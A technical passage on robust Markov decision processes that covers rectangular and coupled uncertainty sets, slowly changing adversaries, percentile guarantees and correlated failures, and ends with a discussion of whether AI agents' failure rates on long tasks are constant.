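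The reward lost while learning matters less over a long run. If the planner cares about the average reward per step in the limit, learning does not lower that average in this example, because the agent earns a reward on every second step, exactly as if it had known $p$. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) extends the idea to coupled sets. An algorithm's regret is the reward it loses while learning, compared with the best policy for the true kernel. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step tends to zero. The paper shows how to convert algorithms with this property into optimal robust policies. Such an algorithm can exist only if the agent can recover from its early mistakes. If the bad state were a trap, the coin-tossing agent would get stuck there in half of all runs.

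Computer scientists study fixed environments as multi-environment MDPs, introduced in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014). A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of kernels over the same states and actions, one of which applies for the whole run. The example with $p=0$ or $p=1$ is a small multi-environment MDP. In *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023), van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges mention two larger uses: a robot that does not know where a stationary obstacle is, and a system that several experts have modelled differently.

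A single policy that works in every environment on the planner's list can need a lot of memory. The agent may have to remember which environments its observations have ruled out, and $n$ environments have $2^n$ subsets. van der Vegt and colleagues prove that policies that reach a target with probability 1 in every environment can need memory exponential in the number of environments. They also prove that deciding whether such a policy exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For some other goals, *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* shows that a policy may need both randomisation and infinite memory.

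A planner can turn any multi-environment MDP into a POMDP by treating the identity of the environment as a hidden part of the state. But general POMDPs are harder. The question that van der Vegt and colleagues studied is EXPTIME-complete for them, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* also identifies questions that are undecidable for general POMDPs but decidable for multi-environment MDPs. The hidden fact in a multi-environment MDP never changes, which makes it easier to reason about than a hidden state that does. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) studies agents that know neither which environment they are in nor its full current state, and warns that letting the environment change at each step can be needlessly conservative.

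### Chains without an agent

The same issue arises for Markov chains, which have random transitions but no actions. An interval Markov chain specifies only a range for each transition probability. An imprecise Markov chain gives each state a credal set, which is a closed convex set of possible next-state distributions. In both models, the analyst can assume that the adversary either chooses one chain for the whole run or chooses new transition probabilities on every visit to a state. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* contrasts its fixed environments with earlier work that treated the choices in different rounds as independent.

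If the ranges at different states are unrelated, the lowest and highest hitting probabilities (the chances of ever reaching a given target) are the same whether or not the chain can change during the run. An adversary trying to raise or lower a hitting probability faces an MDP in which the only reward comes on first reaching the target. It can always solve this MDP by making the same choice each time the chain visits a given state. The bounds on the expected time to reach the target agree for the same reason. An analyst who wants to know whether a system will ever fail, or how long it will last on average, can therefore use whichever assumption is easier to compute with.

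Letting the environment change during the run can alter the worst-case probability of an event tied to a particular time. Suppose a system leaves its current state at each step with probability $p$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Whether or not $p$ can change, the system is certain to leave eventually, and the expected wait is at most 10 steps. If $p$ is fixed, the chance that it leaves on exactly the second step is $(1-p)p$, which is at most 25%. If $p$ can change, the adversary can use 0.1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second, which raises the chance to 81%. The adversary's best choice depends on how many steps have passed, which the state does not record.

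### When the agent cannot see the state

Iyengar proved that, for a stationary policy in an sa-rectangular MDP, the worst case is the same whether the transition kernel stays fixed or changes during the run. Bovy and colleagues show that the two worst cases can differ in robust POMDPs, where the agent acts on partial observations and does not know the exact probabilities.

In a simple guessing game, a device hides a ball under the left cup with unknown probability $p$, and otherwise under the right cup. The agent guesses twice, with no feedback in between, and scores 1 for each correct guess. Suppose the agent cannot randomise. If $p$ is fixed, guessing left and then right guarantees an expected total of $p+(1-p)=1$. If an adversary can reset $p$ before each guess, it can put the ball under the wrong cup both times, so the guarantee is 0. Because the agent cannot see the ball, it varies its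 guesses to hedge against the unknown $p$, and this hedge fails if $p$ can change between guesses.

Tossing a coin for each guess would restore the guarantee of 1, provided the adversary moves before the guess. Randomising does not always solve the problem, however. Bovy and colleagues allow randomised policies and still find that the best achievable value can depend on whether the adversary's choices persist, and on what they call the order of play, which determines whether the adversary sees the agent's latest action before moving.

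The term "stickiness" describes when, if ever, the adversary's choices become permanent. A drone's dented blade has full stickiness because the dent is fixed from the start, and the wind has none because it can keep changing. An intermediate case is a town that will install monitors in its no-fly zones to detect drones. The town has to settle on an arrangement eventually, but it need not do so before the drone takes off. Existing algorithms for robust POMDPs rely on different, often implicit, assumptions about stickiness, so two of them can compute different values for what looks like the same problem.

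### Adversaries that change slowly

Many real environments change only gradually, so some researchers limit how far the adversary can move in one step. Others limit how many times it can deviate. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a system's dynamics stay fixed within each episode and that the total change across episodes is bounded.

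Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, describe the environment by a vector of parameters $\psi$, such as the mass and rod length of a pendulum. The same vector governs every state, and the adversary can change it by at most $L$ per step. If the agent can see $\psi$, the planner can treat it as part of the state and use the recursion

$$v(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\|b\|\le L}\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma v(s',\psi+b)\right],$$

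where $b$ is the adversary's change to the parameters. With $L=0$ this is an ordinary MDP with known parameters. If $L$ is large enough to cross the whole parameter range in one step, the limit does nothing, and the adversary can again choose the worst parameters separately at each state.

The agent usually cannot see $\psi$, in which case the recursion may not converge. For that case, Zouitine and colleagues prove only that a policy's worst-case value changes gradually over time. Their bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, it multiplies the per-step change in transition probabilities by 9,900, although the return cannot exceed 100.

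The approach was tested on five simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker), each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. In one test, a trained adversary could move the parameters by 0.001 per step. In another, each agent ran in 1,000 fixed environments and the worst result was recorded. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches TD3, a standard learning algorithm trained without an adversary, and 1 matches M2TD3, a robust method whose adversary can choose new parameters at every step. The table gives averages over the five robots, with the reported spread.

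| Training method | Slow adversary | Worst fixed environment |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.0 ± 0.63 | 0.0 ± 0.60 |
| M2TD3 | 1.0 ± 0.58 | 1.0 ± 1.01 |
| Random parameters, no adversary | 1.47 ± 0.54 | 0.52 ± 1.16 |
| M2TD3 with a slow adversary | 2.90 ± 0.40 | 1.02 ± 0.68 |
| The same, agent also sees its previous state and action | 2.10 ± 0.55 | 0.58 ± 0.85 |
| The same, agent sees the parameters | 3.07 ± 0.81 | 0.39 ± 0.97 |

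Training against a slow adversary clearly helped when the environment changed slowly, but it did not improve performance in the worst fixed environment. On Ant, it scored −0.06 in that environment, against 1.0 for M2TD3, losing the whole benefit of robust training. At 0.001 per step, a parameter takes 1,000 steps to cross its range, so a slow adversary may never reach the worst values from where it starts. Robustness to slow change from one starting point therefore does not guarantee robustness to every fixed environment in the set. The low score in the last row probably reflects imperfect training, since an agent that sees the parameters could always ignore them.

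Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, limit changes to what the agent observes or does. An ordinary attacker can add any perturbation $p_t$ of size up to $\epsilon$ at each step, like a wind that blows hard to the southeast and a moment later to the northwest. A temporally coupled attacker also has to satisfy

$$\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

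They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/5$; the extra limit would have no effect at $2\epsilon$ or above. Their training method, GRAD, builds up a collection of agents and a collection of attackers by repeatedly training a new member of each against a mixture of its opponents. On the same five kinds of robot, its average reward under coupled attacks on observations was 45% higher than that of the strongest alternative. On Humanoid, it led by 17% under ordinary attacks on actions and by 40% under coupled ones.

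The coupled attackers sometimes did more damage than the ordinary ones, although an ordinary attacker can do anything a coupled attacker can. Liang and colleagues explain that coupling narrows the search, which makes a strong attack easier to find. If so, the ordinary attackers had not found the worst case. Performance under a trained attacker is only an upper bound on worst-case performance, because a better attacker might push it lower.

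The same problem affects *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of agents that must earn reward while keeping a safety cost low. It tested a ball and a car on two simulated tasks each, under coupled attacks on their observations. The permitted change per step grows with every perturbation and never shrinks, so the limit can eventually stop constraining the attack. The study's method had the lowest safety cost in all four settings. The headline 190-fold reduction comes from a setting where its cost was 0.18 and that of an agent trained with random noise was 34.52. An agent trained against a cost-maximising attacker had a cost of 0.36 there.

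In all four settings, the agent trained with this method also earned more reward under attack than when it was not attacked. In the setting behind the headline figure, its average reward rose from 760 to 900. The attacker was meant to lower reward and raise cost, with more weight on reward. On the reported averages, leaving the observations alone would have served that goal better, so the results under this attack are weak evidence of how the agent would do in the worst case.

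## How much pessimism does the assumption add, and when does it add none?

Take a fixed environment, a compact uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ and a stationary policy $\pi$. The pessimism that comes from ignoring the links between states is the gap

$$g(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)-\min_{P\in\widetilde{\mathcal{P}}}R(\pi,P),$$

where $\widetilde{\mathcal{P}}$ is the s-rectangular extension. For the hundred identical doors the gap is zero, and for the alternating doors it is 23 percentage points.

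An exact formula explains the difference. Let $u(s)$ be the worst-case value of $\pi$ from state $s$ over the extension, which the robust recursion computes. For a kernel $P$ in the original set, define

$$c_P(s)=\sum_a\pi_s(a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma u(s')\right]-u(s).$$

This is the adversary's concession at $s$: how much better $P$ treats the agent there than the worst local kernel would. It is zero if $P$ is worst at $s$ and positive otherwise. Subtracting the recursion for $u$ from the Bellman equation for $\pi$ under $P$, and repeating this step by step along the run, gives

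$$R(\pi,P)-\min_{Q\in\widetilde{\mathcal{P}}}R(\pi,Q)=\mathbb{E}\left[c_P(s_0)+\gamma c_P(s_1)+\gamma^2c_P(s_2)+\cdots\right].$$

The gap is the smallest total concession that any kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ allows. With a positive discount factor, it is zero exactly when some kernel in the set is worst at every state the agent can reach under that kernel. If the local worst cases conflict so that no kernel meets this condition, the gap is positive. This zero-gap condition is a weaker version of the simultaneous solvability property of Grand-Clément and colleagues, for one policy and one set of rewards.

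For the machine with two kinds of spare part, the worst part differs between states, but this adds little pessimism. The part that breaks more often is the worst choice while the machine works, but it is 1.59 less harmful than the other part on each visit to the broken state. If a visit after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit, an agent that starts with a working machine finds it broken only 0.2 times on average. The total difference is therefore 0.32, which is the gap between the true worst case of 16.2 and the computed 15.88. For the part that is harder to replace, the total difference would be 0.99. A conflict between two states adds little pessimism if the agent rarely visits one of them.

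### A hundred estimates

Links can also come from statistics. Suppose an agent passes once through each of 100 states and collects an unknown average reward $\theta_i$ in each. Its payoff is the sum of these rewards. The planner has estimated each reward from separate data and wants a 95% guarantee on the payoff. The estimation errors are independent and normally distributed, each with standard error $\sigma$.

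A 95% interval for one reward extends $1.96\sigma$ on either side of the estimate. The 100 intervals together form a box, which is a rectangular set, but the probability that all 100 contain their true rewards is only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. To restore 95% joint coverage, the planner can divide the permitted 5% chance of a miss equally among them, so that each interval misses with probability 0.05%, or 0.025% on each side. That requires a half-width of $3.48\sigma$. By the union bound, the chance that any interval misses is at most the sum of the 100 separate chances, which is 5%. The adversary then puts every reward at the bottom of its interval, and the payoff falls $100\times3.48\sigma=348\sigma$ below its estimate.

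The planner can limit the errors jointly instead. The sum of the squared errors, divided by $\sigma^2$, follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, which stays below 124.3 with probability 95%. The set

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100}(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)^2\le124.3\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the estimate of $\theta_i$, therefore also has 95% joint coverage. It is an ellipsoid (here a ball, because the standard errors are equal) with radius $11.15\sigma$. It is also a coupled set, since a large error in one reward leaves less room for errors in the others. The sum is lowest when all the rewards fall by the same amount, $11.15\sigma/\sqrt{100}=1.115\sigma$ each, for a loss of about $112\sigma$.

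The payoff depends only on the sum, so the planner can also bound the sum directly. The error in the sum has variance $100\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $10\sigma$. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean only 5% of the time, so the 95% bound allows a loss of about $16\sigma$.

In this example, statistical independence makes a rectangular set more pessimistic, because independent errors mostly cancel and the set doesn't reflect this. Even the ellipsoid is far too cautious for this payoff, since the chance of losing more than $112\sigma$ is about 4 in $10^{29}$.

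Much of the excess comes from requiring the set to contain all the true parameters, which is sufficient for a valid guarantee but not necessary. A ball of radius $1.645\sigma$ almost never contains all 100 true rewards, yet it gives the correct 95% bound for their sum and for any other weighted sum that the planner fixes in advance. No single box can give the correct bound for all of these sums. A half-width of $0.1645\sigma$ is right for the equal sum but ten times too narrow for a payoff that depends on only one reward.

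A planner who needs a rectangular set should build it directly rather than extend the 95% ellipsoid. Each reward can reach the edge of the ellipsoid if the others stay at their estimates, so the extension is a box with half-width $11.15\sigma$. It allows a loss of $1{,}115\sigma$, over three times the loss allowed by the box built directly.

The $16\sigma$ bound holds for one payoff chosen before seeing the data. A planner who compares many policies tends to pick one whose errors make it look better than it is, a bias that Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the optimizer's curse. The union bound can account for this too. If there are a million candidate policies, each of which adds some of the 100 rewards and subtracts the rest, giving each policy a millionth of the permitted 5% requires 5.33 standard deviations, or $53\sigma$, which is still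 less than half of what the ellipsoid allows.

### Fitting the set to the decision

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, put the direct bound at the centre of planning. Under their percentile criterion, the planner looks for a policy and a number $y$ that solve

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr\left[R(\pi,P)\ge y\right]\ge1-\delta.$$

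The probability describes the planner's uncertainty about the kernel or the rewards, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of falling short. In the Bayesian version, the probability is a posterior, which combines prior beliefs with the data, so the planner needs no extra allowance for comparing many policies if the prior is sound. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that demanding 100% confidence reduces the criterion to ordinary robust planning.

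Delage and Mannor found that some versions of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. If the transitions are known and the rewards are normally distributed, a policy's return is a weighted sum of normal variables, so its percentile is a mean minus a multiple of a standard deviation, as in the $16\sigma$ calculation. The general problem is NP-hard. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes their approximation for uncertain transitions, whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations at the least-observed state-action pair.

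Most planners therefore build a rectangular set that contains the true kernel with high probability and solve the robust MDP. A standard construction puts a ball around the observed frequencies $\bar p_{sa}$ at each state-action pair,

$$\|p-\bar p_{sa}\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences, $n$ is the number of observations of that pair, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 20 states, 3 actions, 100 observations of every pair and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.65. The adversary can then move about a third of the probability from the best next state to the worst, at every state.

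Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that ambiguity sets built as confidence regions are needlessly large. These sets protect the planner for all possible next-state values and all policies at once, but protection is needed only for the values and policy that solve the robust Bellman equation. Their method, RSVF, builds small sets that are safe for an initial guess at the values, then solves the robust MDP. If the sets are not safe for the resulting values, RSVF rebuilds them to be safe for those values as well.

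Petrik and Russell tested RSVF on a single transition with five possible next states, using 200 simulated datasets of each size. A 95% guarantee should be too high in about 5% of datasets. RSVF achieved this rate, while guarantees from ordinary confidence regions and Bayesian credible regions (sets with a 95% posterior probability of containing the truth) were never too high. In two full MDPs, RSVF's guarantees were never too high either, so it was also more cautious than necessary. They suggest using non-rectangular sets as one remedy.

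The shape of the set at each state matters as well as its size. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, prove that the shortfall from the best percentile guarantee is at most the set's largest span divided by $1-\gamma$. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest expected values the set allows for one state-action pair. A set can therefore be wide in directions that hardly affect the return and still give a good bound.

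In one example, a single transition leads to one of two good outcomes, worth 0.25 each, or to a bad one, worth −1. Two sets of roughly equal volume both have 80% coverage, but the set with the usual shape guarantees a return of −0.06, while the reshaped set guarantees 0.16. If $q$ is the probability of the bad outcome, the return is $0.25-1.25q$. Under the posterior, $q$ is below 0.077 with probability 80%, so the exact bound is 0.15. The reshaped set, which was fitted to a sample, recovers all of the lost guarantee and slightly overshoots the exact bound.

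Across five test problems, reshaping reduced the gap between the guaranteed return and the estimated return by an average factor of 2.8 with Bayesian sets and 1.6 with sets that need no prior. The results behind the second average varied widely. With sets based on absolute differences, the gap shrank by a factor of more than five in a machine-replacement problem, but by 6% or less in three of the other four.

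Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without an explicit set. For each state and action, their recursion takes a low percentile of the next step's value over the posterior. They prove that, with plenty of data, a credible region must in some direction be larger than the set implicit in their method by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}.$$

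The numerator is the square root of a chi-squared percentile with $S-1$ degrees of freedom, and the denominator is the corresponding normal percentile. The permitted chance of error at one state is $\alpha$. With 101 states and $\alpha=0.05$, the ratio is $11.15/1.645$, or 6.8, the same as the ratio between the $112\sigma$ and $16\sigma$ bounds.

Their experiments compared the policies themselves by the 5th percentile of expected return over a separate sample of kernels. In two versions of a pest-control problem, their policies cut losses by 41% and 15% compared with the best policy based on credible regions. The improvement was under 1% in an inventory problem and a small navigation problem.

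These constructions are all sa-rectangular, so they can reduce the pessimism at each state but not the pessimism that comes from combining states. With the 100 rewards, taking a percentile at each state and allowing each a 0.05% chance of error would give a one-sided margin of $3.29\sigma$ per reward. The total loss would be $329\sigma$ instead of $348\sigma$, still twenty times the direct bound. Behzadian and colleagues acknowledge that building regions separately and relying on the union bound becomes impractical with many states and actions. The s-rectangular sets of Ho and colleagues allow for some cancellation, but only among the actions at one state.

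To capture cancellation across states, the set has to be coupled. Li and colleagues construct one from a single recorded run. For a Markov chain, their measure of how far a candidate kernel $P$ departs from the observed frequencies $\hat P$ is

$$\sum_s\hat\mu(s)\,D(\hat P_s\,\|\,P_s),$$

where $\hat\mu(s)$ is the share of time the run spent in $s$ and $D$ is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They extend the measure to MDPs and admit every kernel whose total departure is at most $\rho$. A large departure at one state uses up the allowance for the others.

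The chance that the resulting worst-case value exceeds the true average reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the run, at rate $\rho$. In the long-run limit, provably no estimator with at least this rate of protection is less conservative. Computing the worst-case value requires solving an NP-hard optimisation problem.

### When pessimism changes the plan

A guarantee that is too low does no harm if the planner would choose the same policy anyway. But the excess pessimism usually differs between policies, so it can change how they rank.

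Suppose a boat can take a river route over some shallows and then under a low bridge. At high water it always clears the shallows but gets under the bridge with probability 0.6. At low water it always gets under the bridge but clears the shallows with probability 0.6. It could instead take a canal, where it gets through with probability 0.5 at any water level. The planner does not know the water level, which stays the same for the whole trip.

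The river route succeeds with probability 0.6 whether the water is high or low. A planner who treats the two obstacles separately combines low water at the shallows with high water at the bridge, computes $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, and chooses the canal. The canal's guarantee of 0.5 is correct, but the river is better in every possible environment. With five such pairs of obstacles in a row, the river's true probability of success would be 7.8%, but the planner would compute 0.6% and prefer even a canal that worked 1% of the time.

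The canal's own gap is zero, because its chance of success does not depend on the water level. A planner who checks only the chosen policy will therefore find nothing wrong. The gap that matters belongs to the policy with the best true worst case. Write $W(\pi)$ for the true worst-case value of a policy, $\widetilde W(\pi)$ for its value over the extension, $\hat\pi$ for the policy the planner chooses and $\pi^*$ for the best one. Then

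$$W(\hat\pi)\ge\widetilde W(\hat\pi)\ge\widetilde W(\pi^*)=W(\pi^*)-g(\pi^*).$$

The planner loses at most $g(\pi^*)$ by using the extension to choose. For the boat, the limit is 0.24 and the actual loss is 0.1.

The planner can often put an upper bound on the loss without knowing $\pi^*$. No policy can guarantee more than the best return achievable in any single possible environment, and finding that return is an ordinary planning problem. At high water the boat's best return is 0.6, so a planner who has a policy that guarantees 0.5 knows that modelling the link could raise the guarantee by at most 0.1.

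### In defence of the larger set

A guarantee computed over the extension is still true, however pessimistic it is. Petrik and Russell acknowledge the known limitations of rectangular sets but use them as a simple, tractable and practical model.

The case for the assumption is stronger when the planner is unsure how the uncertainties are linked. The $16\sigma$ and $112\sigma$ bounds both rely on independent errors. If one faulty instrument gave all 100 reward estimates the same error, still with standard deviation $\sigma$, the errors would add up instead of cancelling, and their sum would have a standard deviation of $100\sigma$.

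| Basis of the bound | Loss allowed | Chance of a larger loss if errors are independent | Chance of a larger loss if all errors are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 95% intervals | $196\sigma$ | Almost 0 | 2.5% |
| Intervals widened for joint coverage | $348\sigma$ | Almost 0 | 0.025% |
| Ellipsoid | $112\sigma$ | Almost 0 | 13% |
| Direct bound on the sum | $16\sigma$ | 5% | 43% |

The direct bound, which should fail 5% of the time, now fails 43% of the time, and the ellipsoid fails 13%. The widened box remains valid because the union bound holds however the errors are related.

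The boat's planner faces a similar asymmetry. Ignoring a real link between the obstacles lowers the chance of success by 0.1, but the guarantee still holds. If the planner relies on a link that does not exist, perhaps because a lock between the obstacles lets their water levels differ, the boat may take a route whose guarantee is 0.6 but whose actual chance of success is 0.36, which is 0.14 below the canal's. A planner who doubts the link therefore has good reason to accept the canal's lower guarantee. That guarantee adds no protection if the planner knows that the water level is the same at both obstacles, because the environment that the canal guards against cannot occur.

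## Can an independence assumption make a guarantee too weak?

The $16\sigma$ bound on the sum of 100 rewards failed when the errors shared a source, because it assumed they were statistically independent. Two events are statistically independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. If the events are linked, multiplying their probabilities can overstate or understate the danger. Letting an adversary choose separately at each state can only overstate it, as long as the uncertainty set contains the true environment.

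### One hidden fault, two systems

Suppose something the planner cannot see, such as a flaw in shared software, affects every component of a system. The flaw is present with probability 0.1. When it is present, each component fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. Otherwise no component fails. On average, each component therefore fails 1% of the time.

Three such components might serve as safeguards, with harm occurring only if all three fail. Multiplying their average failure probabilities gives $0.01^3$, or 1 in a million. But the safeguards can fail only when the flaw is present, so the true probability is $0.1\times0.1^3$, or 1 in 10,000. Once one safeguard fails, the flaw must be present, so the chance that the next one fails rises from 1% to 10%.

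Suppose instead that the components are 100 steps that must all succeed. Multiplying their individual success probabilities gives $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. But the run always succeeds without the flaw and almost never succeeds with it, so its actual chance of success is $0.9+0.1\times0.9^{100}$, about 90%.

| Calculation | All three safeguards fail | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the average rates | 1 in 1,000,000 | 37% |
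| Average over the hidden flaw | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| Let an adversary pick any rate up to 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.003% |

The same mathematical fact lies behind both errors. If $q$ is the shared failure rate and the expectation averages over the hidden cause, then for any number $n$ of components

$$\mathbb{E}[q^n]\ge(\mathbb{E}[q])^n\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}[(1-q)^n]\ge(1-\mathbb{E}[q])^n.$$

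A shared rate makes the components more likely to fail together and to succeed together. Multiplying their probabilities therefore understates the danger when harm requires every component to fail, and overstates it when one failure is enough.

Many systems lie between these extremes. If the 100-step run can survive one error, assuming independence gives a 26% chance of failure, still well above the true 10%. If it can survive two, the assumption gives 7.9%, which is too low. If it can survive five, it gives 0.05%, while the true figure is 9.4%. Adding tolerance for error can thus make the calculation underestimate the risk rather than overestimate it, even when the components stay the same.

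The direction of the error also depends on whether the hidden cause affects the components in the same way. The boat on the river had to clear some shallows and a low bridge, and high water helped at the shallows but hurt at the bridge. If high and low water are equally likely, the boat gets past each obstacle with an average probability of 0.8. Multiplying gives 0.64, but the true chance of completing the trip is 0.6, so the product is too optimistic even though a single failure ends the trip.

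A planner who knows the safeguards' average failure rates but not how their failures are linked can give only a weak guarantee. Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time might always fail together, so the planner can guarantee only that the chance of harm is at most 1 in 100.

### When the adversary chooses a distribution

Some worst-case methods also assume statistical independence. In a distributionally robust MDP, the kernel is random, and the planner knows only that its distribution belongs to some set, called the ambiguity set. The adversary picks the worst distribution in this set instead of the worst kernel, which lets the planner use partial knowledge of how likely each kernel is. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) lets the planner bound the probability that a state's unknown parameters lie in a given region. For example, the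 planner might state for each safeguard that its failure rate is zero with probability at least 0.9 and never exceeds 10%.

Researchers usually make the problem solvable by allowing only product distributions, under which the random parameters at different states are independent. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopts this condition, and Yu and Xu call it essential for reducing the problem to an ordinary robust MDP. The reduction also needs some assumption about repeated visits. Grand-Clément assumes that the environment draws a new kernel at every step, unseen by the agent. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Yu and Xu treat each return to a state as a visit to a new copy of it.

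Under these assumptions, nothing that happens at one step carries information about the random draw at a later one. The probability of any sequence of events is then a product of average transition probabilities. If the environment draws its kernels from a distribution $\nu$, the expected return is

$$R(\pi,\bar P),\qquad\text{where}\quad\bar P=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\nu}[P].$$

Only the mean kernel $\bar P$ matters. Grand-Clément proves that the set of mean kernels is s-rectangular, so if the set is also compact and convex, the planner can solve the problem with the robust Bellman equation.

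This method repeats the multiplication error when applied to the three safeguards. Each safeguard is a state with a mean failure rate of at most 1%, so the worst-case probability that all three fail is 1 in a million over the ambiguity set. The shared flaw is consistent with everything the planner stated about each safeguard, yet it makes all three fail together 1 time in 10,000. The ambiguity set excludes this flaw because it contains only product distributions, so the adversary can choose a bad distribution at every state but can't make the three failure rates rise together.

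A distributionally robust guarantee can therefore be too low because the adversary chooses freely at each state, or too high because of the product assumption.

Redrawing the kernel at each step can mislead a planner even when there is only one state. Suppose an agent relies on one safeguard three times. The probability that the safeguard fails every time is 1 in 10,000 if the flaw persists, but 1 in a million if its failure rate is redrawn before each use. Yu and Xu acknowledge that fixed parameters are attractive for statistical reasons but hard to handle. Grand-Clément notes that planning is intractable in general when the kernel is drawn once for the whole run, even if the planner knows the distribution and only two kernels are possible.

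### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The 100-step calculation resembles a popular model of AI agents. METR, a research organisation, measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that each agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human work. We would expect this if a task consisted of many small subtasks that all had to succeed, with independent chances of failure.

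On this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For the best agent in METR's data at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the source of the data, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts they would be about three times shorter.

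Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing fits of a more flexible curve,

$$S(t)=\exp\left[-(t/c)^{k}\right],$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$ and $c$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k<1$. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

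An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have a 99% horizon of 52 seconds if $k=1$, but only 3 seconds if $k=0.6$. In the second case, assuming a constant rate would greatly overstate the agent's reliability on short tasks and understate it on very long ones. Ord warns that 99% horizons are very uncertain, because this curve and METR's fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

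The failure rate can fall with each successful step even if no component of the agent improves. In the example with the hidden flaw, after 20 successful steps, the probability that the flaw is present drops from 10% to 1.3%, and the chance of failing at the next step drops from 1% to 0.13%, because most of the flawed runs have already ended.

Ord's 2025 paper mentions this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes it precise. If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could have been produced by a mixture of tasks that each have a constant but different failure rate, or by a mixture of tasks on which the failure rate rises.

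### Evidence from repeated runs

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined repeated runs of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. If success depended only on the system and the task's length, and runs were independent, a system's runs on a task would all have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. They did in 83%. Tasks of equal length evidently differ in how hard they are for a given system, so a system that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

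Retrying helps less when an agent tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks of a certain length. If its attempts at each task were independent, three attempts would all fail 12.5% of the time. In the extreme case where it solves each task either always or never, they all fail 50% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) checks for such dependence by comparing how often $n$ attempts all succeed with the $n$th power of the single-attempt success rate. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) models the dependence with a hidden state that affects every task in a session, so the chance of $n$ further successes depends on that state.

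Zhao uses repeated runs to ask whether the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose a task has a hidden difficulty $Z$ and its chance of success is $e^{-Z(t/c)^k}$. Two independent runs of that task both succeed with probability $e^{-2Z(t/c)^k}$, which is the chance of one success on an equally difficult task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Averaging over tasks gives

$$\Pr(\text{both runs succeed at length }t)=S(2^{1/k}t),$$

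where $S$ is now the average chance of a single success. With a constant failure rate, asking for two successes is therefore like doubling the task's length. A smaller effect points to a rate that rises within the task.

In METR's two public data releases, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For all five frontier models in the older release, the results pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer release, nine of ten frontier models showed a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating how long they would take.

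The method assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. An apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time, with no change during the task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A hidden cause can make failures cluster even if no failure affects another. AI agents can also respond to their own earlier errors or those of other agents.

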